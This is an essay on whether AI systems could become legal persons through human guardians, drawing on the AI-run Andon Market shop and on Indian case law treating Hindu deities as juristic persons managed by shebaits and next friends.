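# Legal personhood for AI systems through human guardians: lessons from Indian deities and rivers

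## What is a legal person, and why ask whether an AI system could be one?

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or owe duties in its own name. Every living human being is one, and so are companies, universities, states and, in India, Hindu deities. Lawyers have argued since at least the early 1990s about whether an AI system could be one too. *Legal Personhood* (2023), by the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, described the idea as still mostly theoretical. It is less so now because AI agents (AI systems that take actions toward a goal with little human supervision) have begun to do things that normally create legal obligations for somebody, such as ordering goods and hiring staff.

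One such agent, Luna, runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco that opened on April 10, 2026. The start-up Andon Labs built Luna on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the company's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. Luna found contractors and painters, chose the stock, and advertised for and interviewed staff. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. After about two weeks, the shop had made $2,000 in sales and spent about $15,000 on inventory, according to Leib's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026). By September, about $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained, according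 to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Market's website describes the shop as "AI-owned" and is signed "Luna, Owner", but legally Luna owns nothing. The Star says the two founders signed the lease, while The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* says Andon Labs did. The difference could matter to the landlord, who will seek the rent from whoever signed if the shop fails. Thirty-six months' rent comes to $270,000, well over twice what the founders gave Luna to spend. The staff work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes the company's reason: "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone."

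In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. It did so only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the attendance policy it had written. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. To challenge the dismissal, the worker would have to sue Andon Labs, because Luna is not a legal person and no court could hear a claim against it.

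### Personhood comes in pieces

To make Luna a real owner, the law would have to let it hold money and stock, owe rent under a lease, employ people, and appear in court when one of them complained. Lawmakers can grant some of these capacities without the others.

Lawyers usually define a person as whatever holds rights or duties, or can hold them, and a thing as everything else. Kurki thinks this definition fails in real cases. Before the Civil War, American law classed slaves as property and not as persons, yet prosecutors could charge them with crimes and they could appeal their convictions, so they had both rights and duties. Kurki also imagines an adult, Solveig, who can sign contracts and own a house but whom anyone can hit or kill without consequence. She has the capacity for rights, but it would be strange to call her a legal person without qualification.

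So Kurki treats personhood as a bundle. It includes protection of life, liberty and body, the ability to own property, immunity from being property, standing in court, the power to make legal decisions, and responsibility for crimes and other wrongs. No single item is essential, and an entity can have enough of the bundle to count as a person for some purposes only. Kurki concedes that the usual view is easier to explain and draws a cleaner line. For AI systems, though, the bundle asks the more useful question, namely which capacities and for what purpose. Familiar persons already differ a lot:

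| Capacity | Newborn child | Adult of sound mind | Company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own property | Yes, often through a trust | Yes | Yes |
| Be a party to contracts and lawsuits | Yes, through a representative | Yes | Yes, through its officers |
| Make legal decisions alone | No | Yes | Only through human beings |
| Pay compensation for wrongs | No | Yes | Yes, from its own assets |
| Face criminal punishment | No | Yes | Fines, in many countries |
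| Protection of life and body | Yes | Yes | No |

A juristic person, or juridical person, is a legal person that is not a human being. The best-known example is the company, but the idea goes back at least to ancient Rome, where cities could own property and make contracts in their own names. Medieval monasteries needed a similar status because monks could own nothing. Pope Innocent IV declared the monastery a fictional person, which could hold assets but could not be excommunicated.

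Kurki's modern example is a vet named Mary, who puts her practice into a one-person company, Mary Inc. She can now sign as Mary or as Mary Inc., with separate rights and debts under each name. Her main reason is probably limited liability, the rule that an entity's owners do not pay its debts from their own money. If Mary Inc. goes bankrupt, its creditors can take the company's assets but not Mary's house. The company is not protected from Mary's debts in the same way, since her personal creditors can typically reach it through her ownership. Limited liability is why the name on Andon Market's lease matters. The landlord can pursue the founders' savings if they contracted personally, but can generally pursue only the company if the contract is with Andon Labs.

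### Persons who cannot act for themselves

An infant, as the table shows, has rights but cannot exercise them herself. Kurki calls the capacities she has passive. A newborn, Mari in Kurki's example, can own property, and contracts can be made in her name. If somebody injures her, she has a claim to compensation, and the lawsuit is hers. But she cannot choose the lawyer or settle the claim, and no court will hold her responsible for harm she causes. The capacities to decide and to bear responsibility are active, and Solveig, the adult, has those as well.

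Someone therefore has to act for Mari. A guardian, in the broad sense that covers parents, court appointees and public offices, is any human or office that acts in law for a person unable to act for itself. Kurki gives the example of another infant, Lauri, whose guardian, Maria, administers a set of rights and duties in his name that is supposed to benefit him. If Lauri inherits a house, property tax may fall due every year. Kurki argues that the duty to pay it is Maria's, because nobody expects Lauri to do anything, though many lawyers in continental Europe would say that Lauri owes the tax. If Maria stops being guardian, the duty passes to her successor. On Kurki's view, an infant's duties are shorthand for the duties of whoever currently represents the infant.

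Maria could easily abuse this position, so the law imposes a fiduciary duty on her, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in someone else's interest. She may sell Lauri's house to pay for his care, but she may not sell it cheaply to her brother. Company directors and trustees owe duties of the same kind. Maria's duty is hard to enforce because Lauri cannot notice the bad sale or complain about it, so somebody else has to do so for him.

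Children gradually gain the right to decide for themselves. In Finland, parents decide the religious affiliation of a child under 12. From 12, nobody can change it without the child's written consent. At 15, the child can join or leave a religious community with the parents' written agreement, and adults can do so without anyone's agreement. For adults with cognitive disabilities, the United Nations disability convention has pushed the law away from guardians who decide in a person's best interests and toward helpers who support the person's own decisions. That reform assumes the helpers can find out what the person wants, so it offers little guidance for a legal person that has never expressed a will.

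### Where AI systems stand now

Luna has neither kind of capacity. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) discusses this position as object classification: AI systems are things, and people and companies are responsible for what they do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same practice from the victim's side. The law traces harm back to a principal, who bears the obligations and whom the victim can pursue. Legislators are beginning to diverge. A draft bill in Delaware provides for companies managed by an AI agent, while some US states have banned AI personhood.

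Kurki suggests measuring any proposed change on three scales: how separate the AI system's rights and debts are from its owner's, how far its decisions stand without human approval, and how far it is itself responsible for harm. Luna is at or near the bottom of all three, because its money came from the founders and the lab can override a dismissal and would have to answer for it.

People who want to move AI systems up these scales are trying to solve different problems. The most common is harm with no obvious defendant. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) mentions proposals for a legal entity to answer for a driverless car whose "driver" may not control it and whose maker could not predict its behavior. Ownerless systems are a harder case. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an agent that outlives its creator and runs on open-source code from contributors around the world, and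 proposes to follow maritime law, which lets a claimant proceed against a ship itself. Another concern is that an AI system might have interests of its own, which some people would want the law to protect for the system's sake, much as it protects an infant's. Only this last concern gives a reason for purely passive personhood, because a victim seeking compensation needs a person who can pay.

The liability problems also have possible remedies other than personhood. *Operational Agency* (2026) records that in 2019 experts advised the European Commission to place liability for AI systems on existing people and companies, and warned against giving the systems a separate legal personality. Insurance and no-fault compensation schemes could also pay victims without anyone having to decide the AI system's legal status. For ownerless agents, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry that refuses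 any agent of uncertain ownership and lets an agent's credentials expire if it becomes detached from its owner, so that every checkpoint in the scheme turns it away. This seems sensible where checkpoints exist, but it does nothing about an agent operating where nobody checks. The paper leaves open whether the law should ever recognize such an agent as a person.

It is also unclear which thing would be the legal person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* raises the questions of which copy of a language model would be the person if a company ran many, and whose obligations would survive if two systems merged. Company law offers a way around this. On some accounts a company is a fictional entity, and if an AI legal person were one too, it would not have to be identical with any particular piece of software. Courts could sanction it as they sanction companies, but only to the extent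 that it had something to lose.

David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, whom Kurki quotes, think a legislature could simply declare Luna a person, because on their view personhood takes only a decision by a head of state, a legislature or a court. Kurki replies that there must be some limit, since nobody could say what a law conferring personhood on a sip of coffee would mean. For Kurki the limit is interests, meaning that things must be able to go well or badly for the entity. A statute that names a river as a person can then be valid law and still be best explained as something other than personhood for the river. This disagreement matters less to a landlord or an injured worker than knowing who can sign, who owns the assets and who pays.

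Companies are a poor place to look for the answers, because people run them and own them. *From Slaves to Synths?* observes that the familiar juristic persons are all aggregations of human actors. A Hindu deity is a juristic person that is not made up of people. Indian courts have recognized deities as owners of property and parties to lawsuits since colonial times, although human beings must sign deeds, instruct lawyers and dismiss dishonest managers in the deity's name. Luna's position is somewhat different, because it can answer the telephone itself. But a human guardian acting for a non-human owner is the arrangement at issue for AI systems, and Indian judges have spent generations deciding what happens when the guardian is absent, careless or stealing.

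## When Indian law treats a Hindu idol as a person, what is the person?

According to the Supreme Court of India, the person is the religious purpose for which people gave property, not the statue or the god. The statue is a convenient thing to attach that purpose to. Judges took more than a century to say this plainly, and some of their rulings, including one from 2026, are hard to reconcile with it.

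### Gifts to a god

For centuries rulers, merchants and private worshippers gave land and money for the upkeep of Hindu shrines. Such a gift creates an endowment, which is property permanently dedicated to a religious or charitable purpose. The donor no longer owned the land, and the manager, or shebait, ran it without owning it. In England a donor would usually have appointed trustees, who would have owned the land and had a duty to spend its income on worship. Hindu law did not require a trust, so British judges in India had to deal with valuable land that had no owner they could identify.

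In *M Siddiq v Mahant Suresh Das* (2019), known as the Ayodhya judgment, five judges of the Supreme Court of India reviewed how earlier courts had decided who owned land given to an idol. Tax officials faced the same question, because they had to record an owner for each piece of land before they could tax or exempt it. The judges quoted Gautam Patel, who wrote in 2010 that the reason for making the idol an owner "may have been purely fiscal", but they gave more weight to the risks that managers might squander or sell the land and that worshippers might lose access to the shrine.

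The god was hard to treat as the owner because Hindus understand the Supreme Being as present everywhere, and a court has to be able to tell one party from another. The English Court of Appeal explained the problem in 1991, when a temple in Tamil Nadu claimed an image of Siva that a dealer had sold in London. The judges reasoned that all Hindus worship one Supreme Being, so if temple property belonged to that Being, the same person would be on both sides of a lawsuit between two temples.

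Shrivastava and Tiwari (2021), in *Understanding the Misunderstood*, trace the alternative back to at least 1869. That year the Privy Council, which sat in London and heard final appeals from British India, ruled on a dispute over land dedicated to an idol. It held that the land and its rents belonged to the deity and that the shebait was only the manager. The Bombay High Court gave a fuller explanation in 1887.

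### The temple at Dakor

The temple of the deity Ranchhod Raiji at Dakor, in western India, had about 150 hereditary servants, called shevaks, who tended the idol and collected the offerings. For several centuries the temple's income had roughly covered the cost of its services. Then the income rose sharply, and the shevaks kept the surplus. Manohar Ganesh Tambekar, the temple's hereditary manager, sued them for accounts together with some of the priests. The shevaks replied that for all secular purposes they owned the idol and everything worshippers laid in front of it. They accepted a moral duty to keep up the worship but said no court could enforce it. The district judge dismissed the suit. He thought Tambekar was acting out of spite after losing an earlier case to the shevaks.

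The High Court reversed the lower court's decision in *Manohar Ganesh Tambekar vs Lakhmiram Govindram*, largely because of what the shevaks had said earlier. In 1861 they had asked the government of Bombay to remit their income tax on the ground that the offerings belonged primarily to the idol, which owed no tax. In 1878 their lawyer had stated that the idol's debts took priority over the shevaks' share. Some months later they tried to take this back. One of their witnesses said that the shrine belonged to the idol while the idol was present and to the shevaks when it was absent. Justice West called it "a strange, if not wilful, confusion of thought" to present Ranchhod Raiji as a god when inviting gifts and as a block of stone when keeping them for themselves.

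West thought that Hindu law, like Roman law, treats a foundation as a person in its own right. Under the Christian emperors, Roman lawyers had treated things like a church's hospital or its fund for ransoming prisoners as persons that could receive gifts. At Dakor the recipient of the offerings was a juridical person, which West described as "the ideal embodiment of a pious or benevolent idea". Whoever took physical possession of the offerings had to answer for their use, even if he had never agreed to be a trustee, and anyone with an interest in the temple could sue him. The High Court ordered accounts going back to 1872, the recovery of whatever the shevaks or others had taken, and a scheme for running the temple. The shevaks kept their positions and a right to a fair living from the temple.

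West added that the state recognized an artificial person of this kind only subject to control in the general interest, so a court could redirect the money if the purpose became "impracticable, useless or pernicious", or if the funds grew out of all proportion. Indian judges often compare the idol to an infant, but the comparison is weak here because a court could not redirect an infant's inheritance on such grounds.

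Shrivastava and Tiwari point out that West did not clearly separate the deity from the temple as an institution, so the case leaves it uncertain which was the person. Other judges thought the distinction hardly mattered. In 1904, Justice Bhashyam Ayyangar of the Madras High Court wrote that for practical purposes the owner could just as well be the community of worshippers.

The Calcutta High Court had to identify the owner more exactly in a case where the idol did not yet exist. A man had left property for the worship of an image of the goddess Kali, which his trustees were to set up and name after his mother. He died in 1890, but the image was not consecrated until 1894. The objection was that Hindu law allowed gifts only to sentient beings, and in 1890 there was no statue. Chief Justice Lawrence Jenkins upheld the will. "The pious purpose is still the legatee," he wrote, and setting up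 the image was only the way to carry it out. A few years later, Jenkins heard a case in which a river had washed away a temple and its image of Shiva. The people who held land in return for conducting the worship refused to perform it before a replacement image. Jenkins and Justice Mookerjee held that the endowment had not ended with the loss of the original.

### "Juristic entity"

The best-known statement of the doctrine comes from a family dispute. Mutty Lal Mullick of Calcutta installed an idol in a room of his house and died in 1846. His three grandsons later took yearly turns conducting its worship. When Pramatha Nath Mullick's turn came in 1917, he wanted to take the idol to his own house for the year, as he had done before. One of his brothers objected, relying on a deed their father had signed in 1888.

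In *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), Lord Shaw wrote for the Privy Council that a Hindu idol is a "juristic entity" with "the power of suing and being sued", and that its manager's powers resemble those of the manager of an infant heir's estate. He thought the doctrine too firmly established to need citations. A lawyer for the objectors had argued that Mutty Lal left the idols to his son as personal property, and had accepted, when the Calcutta judges pressed him, that the son could have thrown them into the river. Lord Shaw refused to treat a family idol as "a mere moveable chattel" and held that its custodian could not destroy or degrade it. On Kurki's list of the elements of personhood, the idol had gained standing in court and something close to immunity from being property.

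In 1969, in a case about whether a deity could owe income tax, the Supreme Court of India rejected the view, suggested by Lord Shaw's wording, that the image is the person. Justice Ramaswami called it "an exploded theory" that an image becomes a legal person when priests consecrate it. He defined the juristic person as the idol as the representative of the donor's spiritual purpose. That definition still includes the idol, and it does not make clear what happens when the idol is gone.

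### Ayodhya: the purpose outlives the image

In the 2019 Ayodhya case, five judges of India's Supreme Court accepted a Hindu deity as a legal person but refused that status to the land claimed as his birthplace. Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born on the disputed site in the town of Ayodhya, where a mosque, the Babri Masjid, once stood. One night in December 1949, fifty or sixty people broke into the mosque and placed idols of Ram under its central dome. In 1989 a next friend, meaning someone a court allows to sue for a person who cannot sue alone, brought a claim for two plaintiffs, the deity, Bhagwan Sri Ram Virajman, and the birthplace itself, Asthan Sri Ram Janam Bhumi. A crowd demolished the mosque on December 6, 1992, while the dispute was still unresolved.

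The judges treated legal personality as a tool that courts use when existing law has a gap and a new person would make disputes easier to settle. American judges, for instance, had treated ships as persons because a ship's owners might live abroad and know little about what it was doing. It follows, the judges said, that a juristic person receives only the rights required by the reason for creating it, not a standard set, and courts should not enlarge them later. This is close to Kurki's bundle, except that each item must also have a reason. By the same logic, a deity's rights should mainly concern property. Shrivastava and Tiwari argue that deities also have fundamental rights under the Indian Constitution, but when lawyers put that idea to the Supreme Court in litigation over the Sabarimala temple, the Court kept divine personhood within private law.

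Judges treated idols as persons to stop managers misusing the property and to protect present and future worshippers. Both reasons concern the continuing worship that the donor wanted to support, so the judges identified the person with that worship. The image is a visible object to which lawyers can attach ownership and claims. If someone moves or destroys it, the law can still protect the worship, so the person continues to exist. As the judges noted, Hindus routinely submerge idols in water as a religious practice, and it would be odd if each immersion ended a legal person that owned land.

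The deity at Ayodhya had no deed of endowment, so the judges inferred the purpose from several hundred years of worship. This considerably extended the older cases, in which a donor had nearly always given something. Nobody tested the extension in argument, because Rajeev Dhavan, the senior lawyer for the Muslim side, accepted that the deity was a juristic person and argued instead about the land.

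### Why the land was not a person

The plaintiffs' lawyers had a practical motive for wanting the land to be a person. One of them, C. S. Vaidyanathan, distinguished land that belongs to a deity from land that is a deity. If the birthplace was itself a deity, he argued, nobody could possess or divide it. The mosque's presence would then never have given Muslims any right to the site, and the Allahabad High Court would have been wrong in 2010 to divide it equally among the Hindu parties, the Muslim parties and the Nirmohi Akhara, a religious order.

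One difficulty was deciding the physical limits of such a person. A deed of endowment describes the land it covers, but believers may not agree on the extent of a sacred place. In the High Court, Justice Sudhir Agarwal had asked whether the place of a birth meant a room, a house or a whole city, and whether the entire length of rivers such as the Ganga and Yamuna could count as a juristic person. He still accepted the birthplace as a person. In the Supreme Court, the plaintiffs argued that the parikrama, a ritual walk around the site, marked the boundary. The judges replied that people perform it as worship, not to survey land.

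K. Parasaran, another of the plaintiffs' lawyers, also argued that the land was a swayambhu deity, one that reveals itself in nature without human craftsmanship. Hindus recognize such deities in, for example, a rock or an ice formation shaped like a god. The judges did not rule out personhood for such a deity, but they wanted a physical manifestation, and only belief distinguished this plot from any other. If belief were enough, they said, worshippers could make the same claim for the place where a god had married.

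The judges worried most about the effect on other people with claims to the land. If the land were a person, they wrote, all competing claims to it would disappear. Time limits for suing would no longer matter, and neither would adverse possession, the rule by which someone who openly occupies land for long enough can defeat the owner's title. Litigants of another religion could lose their land because of a belief that they did not share and that no court could examine. The judges said that juristic personality must not become "a trojan horse" for this. Earlier Privy Council decisions supported them. In 1933 it refused to decide who owned a hill on the basis that it was sacred to Jains, and in 1940 it rejected a suit in which a former mosque, long held by Sikhs, was one of the eighteen plaintiffs.

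The judges also thought it unnecessary to treat the land as a person. Courts could already protect worshippers' access, deal with bad managers, and decide title under ordinary land law. No party had claimed the land was a person until 1989, although litigation over the site went back to 1885.

The judges also gave a weaker reason, that the land could not be a person because nobody had dedicated anything to it, so there was no donor's purpose to protect. But they had just recognized the deity as a person without a dedication. The better distinction is that property belonging to a deity remains property, and other people can make claims against it under the usual rules, whereas land that is itself a person is no longer subject to those rules at all.

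*The Hindu deity as juristic person* (Govind, 2022) criticizes the claim, common in disputes over other mosques, that a deity's property is perpetual and that the deity therefore still owns the site of a temple demolished centuries ago. The Ayodhya judges said that the person survives the destruction of its image, but they did not say that its title always survives. A deity can continue to exist after losing its land, just as a company can outlive the loss of its factory.

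The refusal did little to help the Muslim parties, because the judges decided title under ordinary law and, as the Supreme Court Observer's *Ayodhya Title Dispute* records, awarded it to the deity. Rai (2019), in *The Ayodhya Dispute in India*, gives the area as 2.77 acres and reports that five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya were allotted for a new mosque.

### A book, its copies, and an idol nobody installed

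If the purpose is the person, the object that represents it need not be an idol. A dispute over land recorded in the name of the Sikh scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, tested this idea. Villagers at Bilaspur, in Punjab, had given the land to a family of ascetics to provide travelers with food and shelter. The family stopped providing either and had the land recorded as its own. In the 1920s, after an inquiry, a revenue officer removed the family's names and entered the Guru Granth Sahib as owner. Decades later the family's descendants claimed the land, but a tribunal for disputes over Sikh places of worship rejected their claim in 1978. On appeal they argued for the first time that the entry was void because a book cannot own anything.

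That argument succeeded in the Punjab and Haryana High Court in *Som Dass and others v. The Shiromani Gurdwara Prabandhak Committee, Amritsar* (1986). The majority reasoned that a juristic person can act only through a manager. Hindu law provides a shebait for the idol, and the Sikh Gurdwaras Act provides a committee for the gurdwara, the Sikh place of worship, but neither law nor custom provides a manager for the book. The two judges in the majority, with Justice Tiwana dissenting, concluded that the book could not be a person and that property given to something with no manager belongs to nobody.

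The Supreme Court sided with Tiwana in *Shriomani Gurudwara Prabandhak Committee, Amritsar Vs. Shri Som Nath Dass & Ors* (2000). It held that a gift remains valid even if the founder names no manager, because a court can appoint one or manage the property itself. On this view, a legal person without a guardian is still a legal person. The judges relied on the Sikh belief that the tenth Guru, Gobind Singh, made the scripture his successor, so that Sikhs revere it as a living Guru. They did not call it an idol, since Sikhism rejects idol worship.

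The High Court majority had also worried that every copy of the book would become a person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* raises the same question about copies of a language model. For the book, the Supreme Court made personhood depend on a copy's role, not its contents. A copy becomes a juristic person only when it is installed in a gurdwara or another recognized public place. Tiwana had already said that a copy at the printer's, in a bookshop or in a private house is simply a book.

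The Supreme Court added that an idol, too, becomes a juristic person only after someone consecrates it and installs it "at a public place for public at large". This is hard to reconcile with the Mullick case, because the Mullicks' idol was kept in a family home. The court did not need this remark to decide who owned the land at Bilaspur, and the Ayodhya judges, who discussed the Bilaspur ruling in detail, did not adopt the remark as a general test. They thought the court had ruled out of necessity, because Sikhs have no idols and it had to find some other object in which the property could vest.

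A recent ruling goes further against the idea that the purpose is the person. *Where Idol Was Never Installed, No Juristic Person Came Into Existence* (Agrawal, 2026) reports an Allahabad High Court decision about some plots of land in Mirzapur. In 1949 the permanent leaseholder gave the plots to another man on condition that an idol of Ram be installed there. The deed made the recipient manager and barred him and his heirs from taking the income. No idol was ever installed. The heirs divided the plots and sold parts of them, and a group of devotees sued as the deity's next friend.

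Justice Anil Kumar-X held that without an idol there was "no juristic person in whom the property could vest". Since there was no deity, nobody could sue on its behalf. Devotion to Ram did not entitle the plaintiffs to question who owned private land, so the heirs kept the plots.

Jenkins, in Calcutta, had upheld a gift to a goddess whose idol did not yet exist, and the Ayodhya judges wrote that a dedication can create a person even if the idol comes later. The Allahabad result is still defensible on its facts. There was no temple, priest or provision for worship, and the judge concluded that the donor never intended a complete endowment and had made a private gift. If so, no purpose had taken legal form. But his main reasoning rests on the missing idol. Read literally, it would let a manager avoid creating an owner by never buying the idol, and in this case the heirs of the man who was supposed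 to install it benefited.

### Whose control?

Jaivir Singh argues in *Juristic Personhood and Property* (2025) that awarding personhood to the idol means awarding rights to the community behind it. On this view, the doctrine is a way of deciding who controls property, and the courts' talk of purposes obscures this.

Judges have conceded much of this. The Supreme Court said in 1956 that the true beneficiaries of an endowment are the worshippers, not the idol, and the Ayodhya judges agreed that only natural persons can enjoy the benefits of an artificial person's property. The judges disagree with Singh about what personhood is for. They present it as a restraint on whoever holds the property. Singh sees it as a grant of power, and he thinks its effect depends on who the opponents are. At Dakor both sides served the same deity, and the ruling limited what insiders could do with the temple's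 money. At Ayodhya the opponents belonged to another religion, and the deity's victory shut them out. Singh calls such property rights a positional good, meaning that their value to holders comes partly from others not having them, and he connects such goods with ethno-nationalism.

The courts' account fits Dakor better, because the shevaks lost control of money they had treated as their own and no rival community gained it. Singh's fits Ayodhya better, except that personhood was not why the Hindu side won, since the judges had refused to let it decide title. It did affect which Hindu party won. The Nirmohi Akhara, which claimed to be the deity's shebait, had a third of the site under the High Court's decision and lost it when the Supreme Court gave title to the deity. In Mirzapur, too, who kept the plots depended on whether a deity existed.

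Personhood may also change more than ownership. *Ritual Presence and Legal Persons*, a study of Indian litigation, finds that a god's involvement in a court case can directly affect ritual and temple practice. The judges' remedy at Ayodhya fits Singh's emphasis on control. They gave the land to a deity that could not run it and told the central government to draw up a scheme for a trust within three months, which left the government to decide much about who would manage the deity's property.

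## Who speaks for a deity, and what happens if that person betrays it?

The shebait normally speaks for the deity. If the shebait acts against the deity, a worshipper or a court-appointed representative can sue in the deity's name. Judges developed these rules mostly in family disputes, and they disagreed about whether a deity is bound by the result when its representative handles a case badly.

### The shebait's office

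Whoever founds a deity's worship is its first shebait and can pass on the office at any time before death. If he does not, it usually goes to his heirs. Lord Shaw gave these rules in the Privy Council's *Pramatha Nath Mullick v. Pradyumna Kumar Mullick And Anr* (1925), a dispute over a Calcutta family's idol. The founder, Mutty Lal Mullick, had not handed the office to anyone, so after he died in 1846 his widow, Ranganmoni, carried on the worship with Rs 600 a month he had left for it. Their adopted son, Jadulal, took over when he turned twenty. Other founders named their successors in advance. In 1869 two cousins in Bengal, Bhagaban and Biswanath Basu, signed a deed that made Biswanath the shebait, to be followed by his sister and wife jointly, then his two daughters, then the daughters' heirs.

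A shebait has to care for the deity and manage its property. A Calcutta judge quoted by Lord Shaw described the daily care: someone sweeps the temple, brings fresh flowers, offers food, changes the idol's clothes and puts it to rest, much as a humble servant would look after the master of a house. But the shebait makes the legal decisions. He holds the land, and in 1904 the Privy Council ruled that the right to sue over it belonged to him and not to the idol. The shebait in that case had been a child when the right to sue arose, so the judges allowed him extra time to sue after he came of age. The deity would have had no extra time on its own account.

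Some of a shebait's decisions are major. Lord Shaw discussed a family that gave its idol to relatives when the endowed land no longer earned enough to pay for the worship. The Calcutta judges had upheld the transfer because the whole family agreed and the worship would continue. In another appeal, Lord Hobhouse had said that a deity, "or those who speak for him on earth", could decline a gift.

Courts have compared the shebait to the manager of an infant heir's estate since at least 1874, and at first they did so to give him enough power. The Privy Council reasoned that if he could do less than an infant's manager, the deity's estate might go to waste and the worship might stop for lack of money. Later judges used the same comparison to protect the deity from its manager, which was more controversial. In a 1941 judgment, Justice Nasim Ali of the Calcutta High Court set out how far the likeness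 went:

| | Infant | Hindu deity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owns property | Yes | Yes |
| Manager | Legal guardian | Shebait |
| Exists for whose benefit | Its own | Its own and its worshippers' |
| Capacity to contract under Indian statute | No | Yes |
| Extra time to sue | Yes | No |

Chief Justice Rankin, of the same court, had called the idea that an idol is a perpetual minor "an extravagant doctrine". A deity also differs from a child in that it never comes of age. A child with a dishonest guardian can eventually grow up, find out what happened and sue, but a deity always needs somebody else to notice the dishonesty and act on it.

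### Where should the Mullicks' idol live?

After their father Jadulal died in 1894, lawsuits and arbitration led to the Mullick brothers taking yearly turns at the worship of the family idol. The idol's hall stood between two adjoining houses, which went to two of the brothers, while Pramatha received money to build a house elsewhere. He moved the idol there for his turns in 1911 and 1914, and nobody complained that the worship suffered. His brother Pradyumna came of age in the meantime and objected in 1917. Pradyumna relied on a deed of 1888 that barred the family from removing the idol until they provided another hall worth at least as much.

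Pramatha won at trial and lost on appeal. The Privy Council thought the appeal judges had misread the deed. Jadulal had given the idol a building but had not given the idol itself to anyone, so he could not tie it to one place. "The will of the idol in regard to location must be respected," Lord Shaw wrote, and the shebait expresses that will. The shebait must keep the worship reverent and proper for the family members who take part.

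That seemed to favor Pramatha, whose turn it was. But Lord Shaw noticed that the brothers were all arguing about their own rights and nobody was representing the idol, although the result might "vitally affect its interests". He also worried about the women of the family, who could not be managers but were entitled to take part in the worship without inconvenience. The Privy Council set aside both judgments and sent the case back to Calcutta. It wanted the High Court to appoint a disinterested next friend for the idol, add the women as parties, and draw up a scheme for the worship. It did not decide where the idol should live.

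The extra representative was necessary because Lord Shaw's principle gives odd results when several people share the office. If the idol's will is whatever the current shebait says it is, then its will was to move in 1917 but would have been to stay put in 1918, because Manmatha, the brother whose turn came next, agreed with Pradyumna. A next friend with no stake in either house could at least argue from something more stable. Lord Shaw did not explain how the next friend should learn the idol's wishes, but presumably he would have mentioned the regularity of the worship and the convenience of the worshippers.

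### When the shebait is the one to sue

Five years later, the Calcutta High Court heard *Sharatchandra Shee vs Dwarkanath Shee And Ors* (1930), a harder case than that of the Mullick brothers, who were not stealing from anyone. Baidyanath Shee had endowed a family idol in 1892 and, to guard against bad managers, had allowed his brothers and their sons to remove a shebait who harmed the estate. By 1930 the only ones still alive were Dwarkanath, who was the shebait, and his son. Two relatives accused Dwarkanath of letting the property fall into disrepair, neglecting the worship and pocketing the income, and accused his son of helping him. The two accused men were therefore the only people who could still remove the shebait.

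The defense lawyer argued that the law offered no remedy because the relatives had no rights under the deed, the public could not interfere in a private endowment, and only a shebait could sue on an idol's behalf. He accepted that, on this view, Dwarkanath could throw the idol into the Ganges and keep the property. Justice Lort-Williams replied that nobody could expect a shebait to sue himself. He let the idol sue through a next friend and appointed one of the relatives, Sharatchandra, because Sharatchandra had no interest in the endowment.

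In 1955, the Calcutta High Court still called it a "difficult question" whether an ordinary worshipper could step in without a court appointment (*Sm. Sushama Roy vs Atul Krishna Roy And Anr*). The Supreme Court of India answered it in *Bishwanath And Anr v. Shri Thakur Radhaballabhji & Ors* (1967). In January 1942 Lala Jagan Prasad, the manager of a deity in Kanpur, had sold the deity's house to Lala Behari Lal for Rs 10,000, and Jagan Prasad took no steps to get it back. In 1946 Yasodanandan, a worshipper who had been helping Jagan Prasad run the temple, sued both men as the deity's next friend.

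The buyer said that the house had belonged to Jagan Prasad personally or, failing that, was so dilapidated that a prudent manager would have sold it. The lower courts found that the price was inadequate and that the sale had not benefited the deity. In the Supreme Court, the buyer's lawyer was left arguing that only a shebait could recover the property and that Yasodanandan had no right to sue.

Chief Justice Subba Rao thought that this would reward the shebait's misconduct. A manager who has sold the deity's house will seldom admit that the sale was wrong. Worshippers could ask a court to replace him and leave the new manager to sue, but that takes a long time, and the deity might lose the property for good in the meantime. Subba Rao compared the idol to a minor whose representative has left it "in a lurch", and held that a person interested in the worship could be "clothed with an ad hoc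 power of representation". He called this a pragmatic solution and rejected two High Court decisions, from Patna and Orissa, that had required worshippers to replace the manager first.

The buyer had to give up the house and pay Rs 1,400 for his past use of it, plus Rs 45 for each further month he stayed. The deity had to return his Rs 10,000 within two months. The judgment does not say where the deity would find the money if Jagan Prasad had spent it.

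Lort-Williams accepted Sharatchandra as a representative because he had nothing to gain, while Subba Rao accepted Yasodanandan because he was close to the temple. Subba Rao cited an earlier ruling that people who go to a temple purely for devotion have a deeper interest in it than its paid servants. An outsider is less likely to want the property for himself, but someone like Yasodanandan seems more likely to notice wrongdoing, such as the manager selling temple property.

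### Anupama's lawsuit

Yasodanandan is easy to approve of because he won. The deity of the Basu cousins, whose 1869 deed had named many future shebaits, had a much less useful next friend.

By 1925 the office had passed to Biswanath's grandson, Jogesh Chandra Chandra. Jogesh sued his own wife, sons and other relatives for a declaration that the deity's land was really his. On November 12 they filed a reply asking the court to grant his claim, and two days later it did. Nobody had made the deity a party to the suit. In 1927 Jogesh borrowed Rs 15,000 against one of the properties. The lender eventually obtained an order to sell it, and the court set the sale for October 25, 1933.

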